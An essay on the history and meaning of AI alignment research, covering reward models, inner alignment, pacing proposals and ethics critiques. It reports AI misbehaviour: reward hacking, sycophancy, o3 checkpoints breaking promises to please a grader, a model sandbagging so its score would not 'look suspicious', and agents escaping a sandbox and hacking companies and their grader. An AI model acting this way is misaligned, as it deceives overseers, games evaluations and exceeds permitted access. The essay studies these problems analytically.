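The word "aligned" probably entered AI research through Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook. In November 2014 he wrote that researchers should stop aiming at pure intelligence and build intelligence "provably aligned with human values". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had previously talked about "Friendly AI", which sounded as if it meant polite AI. A month after Russell's piece, Soares and Fallenstein used "aligned" in a research agenda for the institute to describe a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals.

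In 2018 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a narrower meaning of alignment than Russell's. He called an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants, even if it makes mistakes. An AI that tries to help a swindler cheat pensioners is therefore aligned in Christiano's sense but not in Russell's.

The word "alignment" is now common but still ambiguous. Google DeepMind and Meta have senior staff with "alignment" in their job titles. In September 2026, state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws wrote in a letter that companies were rushing ahead "before solving problems of alignment and safety" (New York State Assembly, 2026). The philosopher Joe Carlsmith began a series of essays on solving the alignment problem by defining which version of it he meant.

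### Five problems for a cleaning robot

In 2016 Dario Amodei, Christiano and four colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. Earlier writers had described versions of all five problems the paper discusses. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, credit the 2016 paper with setting the field's early technical agenda.

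| Problem | The cleaning robot | An earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route | Wiener's war machine sacrifices the country to win on points |
| Reward hacking | Covers its camera so that it sees no mess | A EURISKO rule claims credit for other rules' discoveries |
| Scalable oversight | Cannot ask a person about every object it might throw away | Drexler's machine designs faster than people can check |
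| Safe exploration | Tries a wet mop on an electrical socket | Moravec's untested robots endanger the people testing them |
| Distributional shift | Takes habits it learned in an office into a factory | Yudkowsky's smile detector meets molecular smiley faces |

The paper's main contribution was to turn these worries into experiments. A student could build a small simulated room, reward a program for cleaning it, and count the vases it broke. Samuel had dismissed Wiener's warnings, but a result like this would have been harder to dismiss. The paper also let researchers work on the problems without taking a position on superintelligence.

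### Learning from human judgements

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for teaching a machine a goal that nobody can write down. In one experiment, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having a person watch about 900 pairs of short clips and pick the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. This took the person less than an hour.

The method trains a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each clip a score *r* and assumes that the probability of a person preferring clip A to clip B is

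P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

If clips A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that the person chooses A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores one point more than B, and to about 90% if A scores 2.2 points more. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the person's choices as well as possible. The robot then practises, with the reward model scoring every attempt, and learns to do whatever scores highly.

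The same method works on text. People compare two answers to a question, a reward model learns their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times its size. That November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which used the same approach and made learning from human feedback the first alignment method in wide use.

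Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain that training on human feedback is useful because people can often recognise a good answer more easily than produce one. The method resembles Good's 1982 plan to teach a machine ethics from examples. It also weakens Vinge's prediction that safety would lose in the market, since it made language models much easier to use and companies adopted it for that reason. But the people rating answers mostly reward pleasing the customer rather than protecting outsiders.

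The method teaches a machine to win approval, which is not always the same as doing what people want. In one of the 2017 experiments, a robot that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to put its hand between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping to the person judging. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company had given more weight to users' thumbs-up ratings when training it.

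People also can't judge answers they don't understand. One proposed remedy is debate, in which a second AI system argues against the first one's answer and a person decides which side argued better. Debate might address the problem with Good's plan to ask an ultraintelligent machine how to control it, because a person who could never check the machine's advice might still notice when its opponent has found a flaw in it. Debate works only if a true claim is usually easier to defend than a false one, and if the two systems don't help each other deceive the judge.

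### What has the machine learned to want?

Wiener's war machine failed because its programmers wrote the wrong scoring rule, but a trained network can learn the wrong goal even when the rule is right. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes in its introduction an experiment in which a program played a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program still ran to the right.

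More practice on the original levels could not have revealed the problem, because a program whose goal is to reach the coin and one whose goal is to go right both get full marks on all thousand. Researchers call the problem of choosing the right reward "outer alignment", and the problem of getting a machine to adopt the goal behind that reward "inner alignment". Most writers before 2000 worried about what goal to give the machine, but people who train neural networks also have to find out what goal the network has learned, because nobody programs it in directly.

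The most troubling possibility is that a model learns to produce whatever its grader scores highly. John McCarthy foresaw a simple version of this in a machine rewarded by the press of a button.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of training acted to satisfy the grader or to do what their developers intended. Both aims produce the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, so the researchers trained two copies of the model on invented documents in which the aims conflicted. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's stated the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

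| What the documents said the grader rewards | Broken promises, early version | Broken promises, late version |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

Training had made the model's behaviour depend much more on what it believed the grader wanted. The late version was the more honest of the two when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so anyone who tested it only in that condition would have wrongly concluded that training had improved its character.

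The differences are more informative than the separate percentages, because the documents seem to have made honesty more salient to the model and reduced the number of broken promises. The versions also had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the model that OpenAI released. The upward trend appeared on only some tasks. However, a good control experiment supports the main conclusion. When the documents set users against developers and left out the grader, the model's preference between the two changed comparatively little during training.

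This kind of goal is hard to remove. The obvious remedy for the coin problem is to train on levels with the coin in different places, but adding tasks doesn't penalise a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants, because it will get full marks on those too. Højmark and colleagues also quote a report by the AI company Anthropic on a model that had obtained the correct answers to a test without permission. The model deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

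In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, wrote that the agents had also tried to hack into the grader evaluating them. If the grader was outside the testing environment, the agents had a motive to escape, which Vinge's prisoner lacked.

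### How much attention does alignment get?

The best recent count of papers is in Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for terms used in AI safety and AI ethics. They then used a language model to remove papers that matched a term but did not belong to either field.

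| Kind of paper | Number | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 2,874 | 2.8% |
| Ethics only | 2,959 | 2.9% |
| Both | 609 | 0.6% |

About one paper in thirty therefore dealt with safety. This figure overstates the attention to machine goals, because "safety" here includes subjects such as robustness to unfamiliar data, and because three of the twelve conferences specialise in safety, security or ethics. But the count also leaves out preprints and company reports, where a lot of alignment research appears. Even with these faults, it shows how much has changed since the 1960s, when a list of the serious discussions of machine goals would have fit on one page.

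Staff figures are rougher. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field, estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, 600 of them on technical problems. He counted staff at the organisations he could identify, including many who work on evaluation or policy rather than on the goals of AI systems.

Nobody has a reliable total for alignment funding, since the largest employers are companies that don't publish what they spend on it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) claims that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to the risks, but outsiders can't easily check this. Companies' promises are not a good guide to what they spend. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on the alignment of superintelligence. It dissolved the team within a year, and Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders,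 said on leaving that the team had struggled to get enough computing power. Public money is easier to trace but small compared with the industry. Britain's AI Security Institute opened a £15 million fund for alignment research in 2025.

### Do people still write mostly about speed?

The word "singularity" has also come back. Fortune (2026) reported in July that remarks by Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had drawn new attention to it. Altman had written in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 that "the singularity happens bit by bit, and the merge happens slowly". His picture of smooth progress and of people merging with machines resembles Kurzweil's.

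Unlike Kurzweil in 1999, Altman put solving the alignment problem first in his list of what had to happen. He wanted a guarantee that AI systems would act on what people really want over the long term. His example of failure was the social media feed, which learns what keeps people scrolling, even when this goes against their longer-term wishes. This reaches level 3 on the scale because it explains how a machine can serve one of a person's desires at the expense of another, much as Minsky had warned. But the discussion takes up only a few lines of an essay mostly about how fast things will change and how pleasant the results will be. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine.

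*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives goals far more space. The book argues that companies grow AI systems instead of designing them, and that training a system to behave well does not determine what it will want when it becomes more powerful. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for eating energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners with almost no energy, which nobody studying those ancestors could easily have predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect a superintelligence built with present methods to want something strange and to kill everyone in the course of getting it. They call for an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence.

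The comparison with evolution shows that training can produce unintended goals, but it is weaker evidence that training will always do so. Developers can inspect a model and try again after an unwanted result, which evolution could not do. How much this helps depends on whether they can tell a good result from a bad one, and the o3 experiment suggests that ordinary tests may not be enough. The book proposes stopping on the grounds that nobody has an adequate method for setting a superintelligence's goals, so it stays at level 3, the same level as Altman's few lines.

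"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026, is much closer to the old pattern. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building advanced AI. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces the full text, which is about 160 words long. The letter warns that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and it asks the US government to support work on ways to control the pace. It reaches only level 1 because it doesn't mention goals, values or alignment.

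The signatories included Leike, who now works at Anthropic, and other professional alignment researchers, so they had not overlooked the problem. They wanted a text that people with different opinions of the danger could sign. Soares complained that it was too soft. He asked how security measures and oversight would help against a machine that could improve itself. This is a fair question about the use of the extra time, because the letter's stated purpose, "to address emerging risks", could mean almost anything.

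Amodei said in September 2026 that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying alignment on the models of that time was like studying human psychology on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so he believed that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. That is a good argument for using the time now. But he had helped write *Concrete Problems* in 2016, when the systems were far more primitive, and that work turned out to be useful. A pause in 2023 might have allowed more such work.

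His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), came out in November and proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on self-improvement, and pacing. He wrote that keeping control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back. Together the two essays reach level 4, since they propose a programme of alignment research and a way to make time for it. The five principles are mainly about control. They would let outsiders inspect or delay a model, but they do not include a method for giving it better goals.

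Most of the argument that followed was about how long to wait between models. Amodei suggested a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help to build the next one, and promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days in the meantime. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström calculated that if the point of no return were six model generations away, the promise would delay it by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He wanted Anthropic to stop. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei had also disclosed a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, mainly to protect it from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Vinge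 had predicted in 1993 that competition would make such delays difficult.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is entirely about speed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Taken literally, this means that without AI the pace would have risen by about 20% instead of doubling.

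METR could measure how quickly artificial scientists speed up research, which Solomonoff had to guess. The measurement is still uncertain, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests. The estimate falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

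METR set out to measure acceleration, so it is not at fault for leaving out the models' goals. Public debate emphasises speed because people can measure it, a reason that early writers would have recognised. Lawmakers can write a figure such as 60 days into a bill, but nobody has a comparable number for the quality of a model's goals. One Google DeepMind researcher who signed the July letter explained that people can test whether an AI behaves well, but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters".

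### Present harms, and whose values

Researchers in AI ethics, who study matters such as bias, privacy and accountability, have also criticised the new emphasis. Roytburg and Miller describe these researchers' "distraction argument" that attention to unlikely future catastrophes takes money, talent and publicity away from harms people suffer now, especially in marginalised groups.

The count of papers gives this argument little support, since safety and ethics had almost equal shares. The count doesn't measure money or influence over governments, though, and the argument may be right about those. It has also become harder to call loss of control purely speculative since AI agents broke out of a test and attacked real companies. Safety and ethics researchers seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations between authors stayed within one group, and that 5% of papers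 supplied more than 85% of the connections between the two groups.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that the division is a mistake. They define AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including bias and surveillance as well as catastrophe, and they want people to judge each project on its merits. Many present harms have the same structure as the problems in *Concrete Problems*. For example, if a company trains a program to pick job applicants by copying its past decisions, and those decisions were prejudiced, the program will learn the prejudice, because its makers asked for what they had done rather than what they wanted. But a shared definition doesn't settle how to divide a limited budget between a harm that is certain and one that would be much larger but may never happen.

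The ethicists' other criticism is that alignment researchers ask how to make a machine pursue a goal but neglect the question of whose goal it should be. Even a perfect solution to the technical problem would leave that question open, and could make it more urgent, because a government that wanted to watch its citizens would find an obedient machine more useful than an unreliable one. Dave Karpf raised a related question about the pace of development in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), asking whether the industry should regulate itself. He noted that Amodei's company was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow.

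Alignment researchers can answer that the technical problem comes first, because there is no point arguing about whose values a machine should have if nobody can give it any. This is persuasive for a machine that might escape everyone's control, but less so for the systems that companies already sell, which they can steer well enough for their choices to matter. A company that trains a model on human feedback decides whose judgement counts when it chooses the people who compare the model's answers and writes their instructions.
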